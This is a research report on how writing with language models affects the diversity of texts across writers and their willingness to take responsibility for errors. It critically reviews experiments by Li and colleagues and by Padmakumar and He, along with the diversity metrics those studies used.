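# How writing with AI affects the variety of texts and authors' responsibility for errors

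## How diversity and responsibility are defined and measured

Co-writing with AI means producing a text with a language model that suggests, drafts or edits part of it. Researchers have studied two side effects. The first is homogenisation, which means that texts by different people on the same task resemble one another more than they would if everyone had worked alone. The second is that writers say they are less willing to take responsibility for faults in a text when a model wrote much of it. Both effects depend a good deal on how researchers measure them, and some of the usual measures have quirks that matter later in this report.

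### What the model does for the writer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model has been trained only to make these predictions. Ordinary chat assistants are feedback-tuned models, which have also been trained on human judgements of their answers.

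Suggesting, drafting and editing all use that same process, but the model starts from different text. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) gave essay writers a Tab key that called up five continuations, which they could accept, change or ignore. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built an editor that offers one sentence at a time in grey type, up to 30 tokens long. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) included a mode where the software sent ChatGPT only the assignment (write a story in which someone says "Let's go for a walk"), and participants then asked for changes to the result. All three count as drafting assistance because the model writes new content, whether a little or a lot. Li and colleagues also tested an editing-only mode, in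 which participants wrote the article and sent sentences or paragraphs to ChatGPT for polishing, with a hidden instruction to add nothing new.

If fifty people with the same assignment each ask a model for a first draft, it receives nearly the same input fifty times and samples from nearly the same distribution. The resulting texts differ only because of random sampling and people's later edits. If each person writes first and then asks for a polish, the model receives fifty different inputs that already contain different arguments and examples. Sentence suggestions fall somewhere between, since the model continues what the person has typed so far. Responsibility may also depend on who writes first, since people know where the claims they wrote came from but have to vouch for claims they never made when they receive a finished draft. The amount of text may matter too. *Perceived Trust and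 Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which paragraph-length suggestions, unlike single sentences, improved quality but lowered the writers' sense of ownership.

Drafting and editing overlap, though. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI edits often remove colloquialisms, anecdotes and examples, and removing an anecdote changes the content. The main result of *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), stated in its title, supports treating the two separately, but the paper also finds that "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text.

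People also combine different kinds of help from AI. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, logged 357 requests from 100 people writing short stories with a chat assistant. Editing made up 38% of the requests, drafting 30%, advice on the story 14% and spelling or grammar 3%. However, 91% of the participants asked for at least one complete draft.

Outside the laboratory, people very often ask AI to rework existing text. A summary of research on ChatGPT use from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that 40% of work-related messages are about writing, and about two-thirds of those ask the model to edit, critique or summarise existing text. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that editing makes up almost a quarter of all use of Microsoft's workplace assistant. These figures count requests and don't show how much of the model's wording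 people kept.

### Diversity of what, and between whom

Diversity can be measured within a single text, for example in its vocabulary or sentence lengths, or across a set of texts by different people. The two can move in opposite directions. Ten identical essays with a very large vocabulary would score high on diversity within each text and zero on diversity across writers. A milder version of this may have happened in papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) finds a wider vocabulary in recent years, along with a rise in four-word phrases that papers share.

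Texts can also vary in wording without varying in ideas. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate this with two sets of replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?". The other includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The wording varies in both sets, but only the replies in the first set differ in what they tell the person.

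Tevet and Berant used this contrast to test the measures. They asked crowd workers to write sets of replies with either high or low diversity of content, and to vary the words in both cases. A measure that captures content should score the high-diversity sets higher. Measures based on word sequences did poorly, and models trained to judge the similarity of sentences did better. Human raters did much better still, although they struggled when asked to rate form and content separately. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also finds little agreement between measures of form and measures of content. It also warns that a random set of unrelated sentences looks very diverse, so a diversity score means little without a check on quality.

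### Measures that count words

Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions, which gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, "taxes on sugary drinks cut consumption" and "higher taxes on drinks reduce consumption" share the sequence "taxes on drinks consumption", which is four of the six words in each, so they score 0.67. Adding "never" before "cut" in the first sentence reverses its meaning, but the new version still scores 0.92 against the original.

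The share of unique n-grams is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a collection of texts, divided by the total number of n-grams. "The cat saw the dog" has four distinct words out of five, a share of 0.8, while all four of its two-word runs are distinct. Longer runs repeat much less often. In the essays that Padmakumar and He's participants wrote without AI, the number of distinct words was 12% of the total word count, while the share for five-word runs was 99%. When many essays are pooled, the share drops if different writers repeat each other, but it also drops if one writer repeats herself, so on its own it is an imperfect measure of diversity across writers.

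To get closer to measuring variety in ideas, Padmakumar and He had a language model summarise each essay into key points, about seven on average. They grouped similar points into clusters and divided the number of clusters by the number of points. This approach is sensible, but it judges similarity by Rouge-L, so it still relies on shared words. The result also depends heavily on how alike two points must be to count as one. For the essays written without AI help, the share of distinct points ranged from 0.54 to 0.98 across the cut-offs they tried. The measure is therefore informative for comparing groups at the same cut-off, but not as an absolute number.

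### Measures that use distances

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model computes from a text. Texts with similar content or style tend to get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings $x$ and $y$ agree in direction:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance, $d$, is one minus the similarity.

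Any measure of similarity between two texts yields a score for a whole set. Padmakumar and He define the homogenisation score of an essay $e$ as its mean similarity to all the other essays in $D_t$, the set on the same topic $t$:

$$\hom(e \mid t) = \frac{1}{|D_t| - 1} \sum_{e' \in D_t,\, e' \neq e} \mathrm{sim}(e, e')$$

The homogenisation of the collection is the average similarity across all essays. Similarity was measured with Rouge-L and with BertScore, which compares texts through embeddings.

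Li and colleagues used two scores that run the other way, so that higher means more diverse. For $n$ texts, the remote clique score is the mean distance of a text to the others, averaged over the set. The Chamfer score is the distance from a text to its nearest neighbour, again averaged:

$$\text{remote clique} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(x_i,x_j) \qquad \text{Chamfer} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{j \neq i} d(x_i,x_j)$$

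With cosine distance, the remote clique score is simply one minus the homogenisation score for cosine similarity.

An example with three texts shows how the two scores behave. Texts A and B are 0.2 apart, A and C are 0.6 apart, and B and C are 0.7 apart. The example then adds D, a near-copy of A that is 0.05 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.6 from C.

| Text | Mean distance, A to C only | Nearest, A to C only | Mean distance with D | Nearest with D |
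|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| D | | | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Score for the set | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.225 |

The remote clique score falls by 22% and the Chamfer score by 32%. The remote clique score averages the tiny distance between the near-copies, A and D, with five larger distances. The Chamfer score averages only four values, and the tiny distance counts twice because A and D are each other's nearest neighbour. *Directed Diversity* (Cox, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the remote clique score as insensitive to tight clusters and the minimum distance as a measure of redundancy. The Chamfer score is therefore better for detecting when a model gives two writers almost the same essay.

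The Chamfer score tends to fall as a set grows, even when the new texts are no more alike than the old. A new text can bring an old text's nearest neighbour closer but can't push it further away, although a new text that is far from all the others can still raise the average through its own large distance. The four texts show this tendency. Leaving out each text in turn and averaging the scores of the four resulting trios gives a Chamfer score of 0.25, against 0.225 for all four texts. The remote clique score is 0.39 in both cases. A Chamfer comparison between a group of 30 writers and a group of 80 is therefore unfair to the larger group unless it uses samples of equal size.

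Formulas also vary between papers. Cox and colleagues divide the sum of distances by $n^2$, so their average includes each text's zero distance to itself. With this formula, the remote clique scores in the example would be 0.33 and 0.29. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines them.

A cosine similarity of, say, 0.8 also means little by itself. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that different language models converge on the same answers. The original paper had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, whose typical similarity is about 0.11. The re-examination instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs already had a median similarity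 of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from answering the same question. All the pairs came from models, so a shared model style may also have raised their similarity, and a matched set of human answers would provide stronger evidence. Co-writing experiments should therefore compare people with and without AI on the same task, as the better ones do.

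The choice of embedding model also shifts the scale. In Liu and Shu (2026), *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, random pairs of Reddit comments have an average similarity of 0.92 under one model and 0.11 under another. The paper also shows that text length alone can change the score. Jo and Raghavan respond to these problems by treating diversity as something no single measure captures. They chose seven embedding models and four word-based measures in advance and looked for the overall pattern. Every text's score includes its similarity to every other text, so the scores are not independent, and an ordinary t-test makes the result look more certain than it is. Jo and Raghavan therefore estimated the uncertainty by recomputing the averages with one participant left out at a time.

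### Feeling, saying, signing and answering for a text

Suppose someone writes an article with ChatGPT, and a reader complains that it contains an invented quotation. The writer may feel responsible for the error. In a survey, she may say that she would accept responsibility. She may also feel that the article is hers, which is called psychological ownership. Declared authorship refers to the byline, which may name her alone or also mention the model. Her editor may hold her responsible regardless of what she feels or says.

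A person can easily feel ownership of a text without accepting responsibility for it, or the reverse. An official who signs a letter that a colleague drafted may feel no ownership of it but still accept responsibility as part of the job. A novelist may feel that a story is wholly hers but blame the AI model for a wrong date in it.

Li and colleagues measured stated willingness to take responsibility. After the writing task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they were "willing to take the responsibility" if critics found fault with the article. Separate items covered deceptive content, plagiarism, invasion of privacy and discrimination. If the groups were alike to begin with, a lower average in one is probably due to the kind of help its members received. The ratings don't show what participants would do if they were actually criticised, because the criticism was hypothetical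 and agreeing had no consequences. A low rating could mean that a participant thinks the fault would be the model's, or that they suspect the draft contains copied text and prefer not to vouch for it. The second is a judgement about the text, and arguably a prudent one. Averages are also ambiguous, since a drop of half a point could mean that half the writers moved one step down the scale or that one in eight moved four.

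Li and colleagues measured psychological ownership with a single separate item on the same scale, agreement that one feels ownership over the final article. Zhang and colleagues defined it as the felt sense that the text is "mine", distinct from legal authorship, and averaged four ratings from 1 to 7 for ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. The responsibility item, "How responsible do you feel for the text you wrote?", directly measures felt responsibility, but the average doesn't show how that rating changed. A one-point fall in the average could mean that all four ratings fell by one point, or that emotional connection fell by four while the other three, including responsibility, stayed the same. A fall in psychological ownership on this scale is therefore weak evidence about responsibility unless the separate ratings are available.

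Declaring authorship is an act, so researchers can observe it by letting people choose a byline or a disclosure and recording the choice. A rating scale can only capture what people think they would choose. The byline does not show how much of the text the model wrote.

A writer's self-report does not measure whether others hold the writer responsible. Readers can rate how much they blame a writer, but editors, employers and courts impose the consequences, under rules that need not refer to anyone's feelings. In their study, for example, Jo and Raghavan told participants who had access to AI that they were ultimately responsible for the text they submitted. This rule applied equally to anyone who felt that the assistant had written the whole story.

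## The 2024 experiment that measured both effects

In an experiment presented at CHI in May 2024, Li and colleagues measured both diversity across writers and willingness to take responsibility, with separate groups for drafting and editing assistance. The assistant was ChatGPT. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that uses articles from the same round of writing, names the model as GPT-3.5-turbo. That model is now several generations old, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current assistants. Participants also chose for themselves whether to use AI, which is a bigger problem for interpreting the results.

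### The task and the job offers

The participants were 379 US workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They were randomly assigned to write either an argumentative essay or a story, on one of three topics. Each had up to 45 minutes to write 200 to 250 words. The essay topics came from an English-language exam and included a higher tax on junk food. One of the story prompts was about a character who realises they are on the wrong path.

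Some participants wrote alone, some had ChatGPT polish what they wrote, and the rest started from a complete ChatGPT draft. The last group could ask for as many changes as they liked, then put together the final text in a separate window, where they could paste ChatGPT's text, rework it or write their own.

Each participant chose between writing alone for $3 and writing with AI for a random amount between $1.50 and $4.50. The AI option came with editing assistance for 183 participants and drafting assistance for the other 196. For example, a participant might choose between $3 for writing a story alone and $2.25 for starting from ChatGPT's draft. Participants knew their topic and had watched a two-minute video about the tool before they chose. Everyone also received $2 for taking part, and writers earned another $2 if other workers rated their article in the top 10% for its topic.

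### What people would give up for AI help

The random pay allowed Li and colleagues to put a price on the help. They fitted a curve to the choices:

$$\Pr(\text{choose AI}) = \Phi(a + b\,\Delta w)$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the pay for the AI job minus $3, $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. The predicted probability is 50% when $\Delta w = -a/b$, which is where the typical participant doesn't care which job they get. If this happens when the AI job pays $0.85 less, the help is worth $0.85 to them.

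That was the result for drafting, and it amounts to 28% of the pay for writing alone. Editing was worth only $0.10. The values varied a lot with the task and with how confident participants were in that kind of writing:

| Group | Essay, editing | Essay, drafting | Story, editing | Story, drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | $0.17 | $0.45 | $0.06 | $1.24 |
| Lower confidence | $0.26 | $0.68 | $0.43 | $1.36 |
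| Higher confidence | $0.08 | $0.17 | −$0.36 | $1.01 |

The negative value means that confident story writers wanted extra pay to accept the editing tool.

Li and colleagues suggest that people may have paid for drafting mainly to save time, but the prices match the time savings poorly. Participants with an AI draft finished their essays 3.8 minutes sooner than those who wrote alone, after adjustment for background. That time was worth about $0.83 at the $13.12 an hour that a typical participant earned by writing alone, but they valued the help at $0.45. For stories, they valued the help at $1.24, although the saving was about 1.5 minutes, worth $0.34, and was not statistically significant. Participants made their choice before using the tool, so they may have expected to save more time on stories than they did. They may also have been paying to avoid inventing a plot.

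The low price of editing is probably due partly to the pay scheme. One writer in ten received the $2 bonus, so an average writer could expect $0.20 from it, and doubling the chance of winning would have added only another $0.20. Editing would be worth more to someone applying for a job.

People can also undervalue AI help. In the experiment in *Coach not crutch* (2025), practicing with an AI tool improved people's writing more than personal feedback from experienced human editors did. Forecasters had expected the AI practice to be less worth paying for than the editors' feedback.

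### The fall in willingness to take responsibility

After the task, participants used the five-point agreement scale to say whether they were "willing to take the responsibility if my article is criticized for containing deceptive content", such as misinformation. The statements about plagiarism (text highly similar to someone else's), privacy and discrimination had the same form.

Li and colleagues compared each AI group with the people who wrote alone, using a regression that adjusted for age, gender, race, education, pay, writing confidence and experience with ChatGPT. The table gives the differences in points on the five-point scale, with standard errors in brackets. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when there are more comparisons.

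| Criticism | Essay, AI drafting | Essay, AI editing | Story, AI drafting | Story, AI editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | −0.53 (0.17)* | −0.18 (0.20) | −0.45 (0.16)* | −0.39 (0.18) |
| Plagiarism | −0.33 (0.22) | −0.04 (0.24) | −0.32 (0.20) | −0.38 (0.22) |
| Privacy | −0.73 (0.20)* | −0.32 (0.23) | −0.33 (0.20) | −0.51 (0.22) |
| Discrimination | −0.60 (0.19)* | −0.26 (0.22) | −0.17 (0.19) | −0.35 (0.22) |

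With AI drafting, participants were about half a point less willing to take responsibility for misinformation in both essays and stories (corrected p = 0.015 and 0.028). In essays, the differences for privacy and discrimination were larger (p = 0.002 and 0.014). The difference for plagiarism was not significant in either essays or stories.

These drops are noticeable, but most participants probably didn't refuse responsibility. The coefficients in the published tables imply that a typical participant who wrote an essay alone rated the misinformation item at about 4 or a little higher. A typical participant with an AI draft would have rated it at about 3.5 or higher, which is still closer to agreeing than disagreeing.

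Psychological ownership fell much further, with ratings 1.32 points lower for AI-drafted essays and 0.75 points lower for AI-drafted stories than for articles written alone. The difference for essays was about two and a half times the difference for misinformation. Many people apparently felt much less ownership of a text but remained fairly willing to answer for it.

### Would the same people have felt less responsible anyway?

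The experiment randomly assigned which job offer people saw and how much it paid, but participants chose whether to accept it. People who want to finish quickly may be more eager for a ready-made draft and less willing to take responsibility for its contents. In that case, the AI group would give lower ratings even if AI had no effect on anyone.

The regression adjusts for some differences of this kind, such as writing confidence. Less confident writers valued AI drafting more, and in stories each extra point of confidence went with a rating 0.14 points higher on the misinformation item. Even without the adjustment, confidence would be a weak explanation, since a one-point gap in confidence between the groups would account for less than a third of the 0.45-point difference. But the regression can't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as conscientiousness or interest in the topic. Familiarity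 with ChatGPT is also a poor variable to adjust for, because participants reported it after the writing task, which may have changed their answers.

The results for pay hint that selection mattered. Higher pay went with greater willingness to take responsibility on all four items in both essays and stories, although only one of the eight coefficients was significant before correction (0.34 points per dollar, for discrimination in essays). Everyone who wrote alone earned $3, so the coefficients compare AI users who earned different amounts. Extra money may make people feel more answerable for their work. But someone who accepts AI help for $2 is likely to be keener on it than someone who accepts only at $4, and the keenest users may be the least willing to take responsibility. The data can't separate these explanations.

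In the paper's abstract, Li and colleagues describe the fall in accountability as a risk of drafting assistance, which is a causal claim. They are more careful in the disclosure paper, saying they don't intend to draw causal conclusions from comparing readers' ratings across the three writing modes, because writers chose their own mode. The same caution should apply to the writers' ratings of responsibility.

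The random pay could in principle have helped. Higher pay led more people to choose AI, whatever their character. An analyst could therefore ignore what people chose and compare everyone who saw a high offer with everyone who saw a low one. This is called an instrumental variable method, and in its simplest form the estimate is

$$\text{effect of AI} = \frac{\text{mean rating with high offers} - \text{mean rating with low offers}}{\text{share using AI with high offers} - \text{share using AI with low offers}}$$

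Suppose that half the people who see the drafting offer get an average of $3.75 and half get $2.25, that 85% accept the high offers and 35% accept the low ones, and that using an AI draft lowers the rating by 0.5 points. The average rating should then be 0.25 points lower with high offers, because the share of people using AI is 50 percentage points higher. Dividing the rating difference of −0.25 by the 0.5 difference in AI use gives −0.5, which matches the assumed effect.

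Two problems would make this estimate unreliable. First, if individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the estimate for 100 people has a standard error of about 0.4. A result of −0.5 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to 0.3, which includes zero. Second, the method assumes that pay affects responsibility only by changing who uses AI. In the example, people with high offers earn $0.90 more on average. If each extra dollar raised their willingness by 0.2 points, the gap of 0.25 would shrink to 0.07 and the estimate would be −0.14 instead of −0.5. So the random pay could have provided a useful check, but probably not a convincing correction.

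Assigning people to a writing mode at random would have been much better for this question. Jo and Raghavan did this in their co-writing experiment, and they registered their design and analysis plan in advance. Li and colleagues let people choose because they also wanted to measure how much people would pay for a mode, which random assignment wouldn't have shown.

### A hypothetical question

The participants were responding to imagined criticism, not real errors, and faced no penalty for agreeing. Some of the criticisms were also far-fetched for these texts. A short essay about taxing junk food is unlikely to invade anyone's privacy, yet privacy showed the largest drop in AI-drafted essays. If participants had weighed the specific risks of AI text, plagiarism might have stood out instead. The answers may therefore reflect a general distance from the text more than a judgement about particular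 faults. Some participants may also have been admitting that they hadn't checked the draft closely.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested sentences with planted spelling or grammar mistakes. All participants watched a video about how to use the assistant, and half saw a version that also explained how the system works. Those who heard the explanation found the tool easier to use, but their letters had more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. Both groups used AI, so the experiment can't show whether people are more careless with AI text than with their own. It suggests that a writer's attitude to the tool can be a poor guide to how well they check its output.

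The result also suggests that small samples can mislead. In a pilot with eight people, Rismani and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had heard the explanation and 22% of those accepted by people who had not.

### Editing is not in the clear

None of the differences for editing assistance remained significant after correction, but that is not enough to conclude that editing leaves responsibility intact. All eight editing coefficients are negative, and two of those for stories were significant before correction, at −0.39 for misinformation and −0.51 for privacy.

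Responsibility drops more with AI drafting than with AI editing only in the essays. Averaged over the four items, the drop in essays is 0.55 points with drafting and 0.20 with editing. In stories, it is 0.32 with drafting and 0.41 with editing. Li and colleagues report significant differences in responsibility only between AI drafting and writing alone, so they have no firm evidence that drafting lowers responsibility more than editing does.

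The estimates for editing are also imprecise. For misinformation in essays, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.21. The study is therefore compatible with editing having no effect on willingness to take responsibility, but also with editing lowering it slightly more than the estimate for drafting. Fewer people accepted the editing offer, and with groups of this size an effect would have to be about 0.4 points to reach significance, even before correction.

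Editing did have better results than drafting on other measures. Essay writers who started from an AI draft enjoyed the work less, felt less able to express themselves, and were less proud of the result than those who wrote alone. Li and colleagues found no significant drop in any of these ratings with editing. Both kinds of help reduced grammar and spelling mistakes, by about two to three per article with editing and about two with drafting.

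### Diversity across writers

Li and colleagues compared articles on the same topic written in the same mode, using the remote clique score (mean distance) and the Chamfer score (distance to the nearest neighbour). AI-drafted essays were less diverse on both scores than those written alone and edited ones (p < 0.001 in every comparison). The evidence was weaker for stories. AI-drafted stories were less diverse than those written alone on the remote clique score (p = 0.021) and the Chamfer score (p = 0.043), but significantly less diverse than edited stories only on the remote clique score (p = 0.042). Editing did not significantly change diversity compared with writing alone.

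The sets were not the same size, which matters because the Chamfer score tends to fall as a set grows. Li and colleagues give the counts in the disclosure paper, where the total is slightly larger, at 407 articles:

| Writing mode | Essays | Essays per topic | Stories | Stories per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 89 | about 30 | 69 | 23 |
| AI editing | 49 | about 16 | 58 | about 19 |
| AI drafting | 68 | about 23 | 74 | about 25 |

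For essays, more people wrote alone than used an AI draft, which should have lowered the Chamfer score for those who wrote alone. Sets of equal size would probably have shown a bigger gap. The edited set was smaller than the AI-drafted one, which gave it an advantage. For stories, the AI-drafted set was a little larger than the set written alone, so the difference may be slightly exaggerated. Because the p-value was 0.043, even a slight exaggeration could matter. The remote clique score doesn't have this problem, and it showed the same pattern.

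The statistical test adds some uncertainty. Li and colleagues say they computed the scores for each topic. If the test used one score per topic, it compared only three values in each mode, and three topics are a weak basis for conclusions about essays or stories in general. If it used one score per article, the scores were not independent and the p-values would be too small. The essay result could remain significant with a somewhat larger p-value, but the story result could not. The scores appear only in a chart, so it is less clear how much diversity fell than whether it fell.

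Self-selection is a less serious objection to the diversity result than to the result on responsibility. It could explain the diversity result by itself only if people who like AI help would have written unusually similar articles on their own, which is possible but not very likely. An obvious cause is that everyone with the same topic in the drafting mode began with ChatGPT's reply to the same request. Selection could still have increased the effect if the people who chose AI were those most inclined to submit the draft nearly unchanged. Text length is also unlikely to explain the result, because all the articles had to be between 200 and 250 words.

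This setup also limits how far the result applies. A writer who tells a chat assistant about her own experience and asks for an essay based on it gives the model details that other writers don't. Participants in the experiment could add such details only after reading ChatGPT's version, when some may already have settled on its plot or argument.

The writers seem to have noticed some of the loss. Those with AI-drafted essays rated their article's uniqueness 0.79 points lower than those who wrote alone. For stories, the difference was 0.35 points and was not statistically significant after correction. Li and colleagues don't report whether the writers whose articles most resembled the others were also the least willing to take responsibility. They could have checked this with the same data, since every article has both an average distance to the others and a responsibility rating from its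 author.

### Follow-ups and later experiments

In the disclosure paper, Li and colleagues had 786 new participants rate articles from the experiment on a five-star scale. About half knew whether and how the author had used AI. The AI-drafted articles received higher ratings than those written alone, but readers who knew about the AI draft rated them lower than readers who didn't (p < 0.001 for both essays and stories). Knowing that ChatGPT had only edited an article lowered the ratings of stories (p = 0.011) but did not significantly affect those of essays. A writer can therefore get higher ratings by using an AI draft, though disclosing it reduces them, even as the set of articles becomes less varied.

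Later experiments have tested parts of the original result, but none of those described here repeated the four questions about responsibility. Zhang and colleagues came closest, with a study of 176 people recruited in autumn 2025 that used GPT-4o, a newer model. Each participant wrote with and without AI, so differences between people can't explain the result. Their ownership score, which combines felt responsibility with three other ratings, was 0.85 to 1.03 points lower with AI on a seven-point scale. However, some of the drop may come from the type of text, because everyone wrote an email without AI and a proposal and a cover letter with it.

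In an experiment reported by Penn State, researchers randomly assigned people to write without AI, work actively with it, or copy and paste its answers. Copying reduced feelings of ownership by nearly 20%. This makes it less likely that self-selection explains the whole drop in ownership that Li and colleagues found, but the question of responsibility remains open.

On diversity, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) supports the idea that complete answers influence writers more than partial help does. Participants' texts moved closest to the AI's suggestion when it was a full answer instead of an outline. The similarity was clearer in wording and structure than in overall meaning, where the increase was not consistently significant. The study compared participants' texts with the AI's text, not with other people's, but if many writers receive nearly the same answer, moving towards it will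 usually make their texts more similar to each other.

Expert writers may react differently from paid workers on a small task. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) gave scientists incentives to revise abstracts well and studied how they edited ones written by AI and by people. The scientists reported equal responsibility for checking the correctness of both, though in interviews they emphasized checking more when the text was AI-written. Those with PhD-level experience also edited the AI abstracts heavily. Feeling obliged to check a text is different from being willing to take the blame for it, but a scientist who puts her name on an abstract has more to lose from an error than a Prolific worker whose article won't be published.

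## Opinion essays written with two kinds of language model

In 2023, Padmakumar and He ran an experiment that largely avoids the self-selection problem in Li and colleagues' study. They presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Writers wrote essays both with and without AI, and the essays they wrote with help were chosen at random. The experiment also compared a base model with a feedback-tuned one, so it provides evidence on whether AI makes texts more alike and why.

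### The writers and the software

Padmakumar and He hired 38 native English speakers with writing or copy-editing experience through Upwork, a website for freelancers. In each session, a writer produced three essays of around 300 words on different topics: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a model tuned with human feedback. The order and the topics were random. Writers completed one to three sessions each, which gave 300 essays, ten per topic in each condition. The ten topics came from a New York Times series for students and included whether colleges should pay their athletes and whether risky sports are selfish.

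Pressing Tab brought up five suggestions of up to 30 tokens each, and writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay. The instructions encouraged them to ask more often, so they probably used the AI more than they would have by choice. The software logged every keystroke, so each character of the final essay can be traced to the person or the model. Both models sampled tokens fairly randomly, so overly predictable sampling is unlikely to explain a loss of variety.

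The table shows how writers used the two models and how similar the essays were. Higher homogenisation scores mean more similar essays.

| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions per essay | | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Requests that led to an accepted suggestion | | 71% | 70% |
| Characters written by the model | | 36% | 32% |
| Homogenisation, key points (Rouge-L) | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
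| Homogenisation, whole essays (Rouge-L) | 0.1498 | 0.1523 | 0.1621 |
| Homogenisation, whole essays (BertScore) | 0.6044 | 0.6130 | 0.6318 |
| Share of unique five-word runs | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Share of distinct key points (at one cut-off) | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.877 |

Essays written with InstructGPT were the most alike on every measure. GPT-3 contributed slightly more text than InstructGPT, but essays written with it did not differ significantly overall in similarity from those people wrote alone. The amount of AI text therefore can't explain the difference between the two models.

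### How small the differences are

The rise in the Rouge-L score from 0.1498 to 0.1621 means that two 370-word essays share about 60 words in the same order instead of 55. Many of those are words like "the" and "of", and a reader comparing two of the essays side by side would not notice the difference.

The share of five-word runs that are repeats rises from 0.9% when people wrote alone to 2.3% with InstructGPT, or from about three repeats per essay to eight. The runs overlap, so a repeated phrase of nine words counts as five repeats. Much of the repetition is also harmless, because an essay can restate the question without losing an idea. The most common runs in the InstructGPT essays include "selfish to pursue risky sports" and "to focus on animal welfare", which come from the assignment.

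The key points are better evidence of a loss of ideas. Essays written with InstructGPT had significantly fewer distinct points than those in either of the other groups at all four cut-offs. Padmakumar and He tested this difference by shuffling the essays between two conditions 1,000 times and recalculating it each time.

The results for individual topics are less reliable. Padmakumar and He write that whole essays were significantly more alike with InstructGPT than without AI on eight of the ten topics, but the p-values they print are below 0.05 on only seven. For key points, they report six topics, but the printed p-values are below 0.05 on five with Rouge-L and four with BertScore. The key points of GPT-3 essays also differed "significantly" from those of essays written without AI on five topics with Rouge-L, though there was no clear difference overall. With ten essays per topic and scores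 that all depend on one another, these t-tests probably give significant results too easily, so the agreement between measures is more convincing than any single p-value.

A small effect could still matter when many people use the same model. Having more writers doesn't in itself raise the average similarity between two essays, but it does increase the number of essays that repeat a popular suggestion. Suppose a model leads one writer in twenty to the same argument about risky sports. The chance that at least two of ten essays contain it is only about 9%, so an experiment of this size would usually miss the repetition. Among 100,000 essays, about 5,000 would contain the argument. Someone who reads twenty of them would see it about once and find nothing unusual, while an examiner who marks 500 would see it about 25 times. Unusual arguments can still appear as long as people write most of the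 text themselves, as they did in this experiment.

The less varied essays don't seem to have been any better. Padmakumar and He had one essay per topic from each condition rated for relevance, grammar and depth, and the average ratings were nearly equal, but ten essays per condition is a very small sample.

### Tracing the repetition to the model

InstructGPT could have made the essays more alike by supplying similar text to different people or by changing what people wrote themselves. Padmakumar and He used the keystroke logs to help separate these two effects.

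The researchers first compared the five suggestions in each menu. InstructGPT's suggestions had an average Rouge-L similarity of 0.20 to one another, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3, so writers using InstructGPT chose from a less varied set. This measures variety within one writer's menu, not across writers, but InstructGPT's essays were also more alike than GPT-3's when the models wrote whole essays alone. Writers accepted suggestions from both models at about the same rate, so InstructGPT's narrower range of text could carry over into their essays.

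Padmakumar and He then assigned each word to the person or the model, according to who had written most of its characters, and counted the five-word sequences that came entirely from one of them. The writers' own sequences showed the same pattern of repetition whether the writers worked alone, with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT. The extra repetition was in the text that InstructGPT wrote.

To trace where ideas came from, the researchers matched each key point to the sentence in the essay that shared the most words with it. If the model had written more than half of that sentence's characters, they credited the point to the model. In one essay, for example, they credited the model with the point that screen time is a problem for everyone, not only students. The model supplied about 40% of the key points in a typical essay, but none in some essays and all in others. The points from InstructGPT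 were more alike across essays than those from GPT-3, while the writers' own points were equally alike in both groups.

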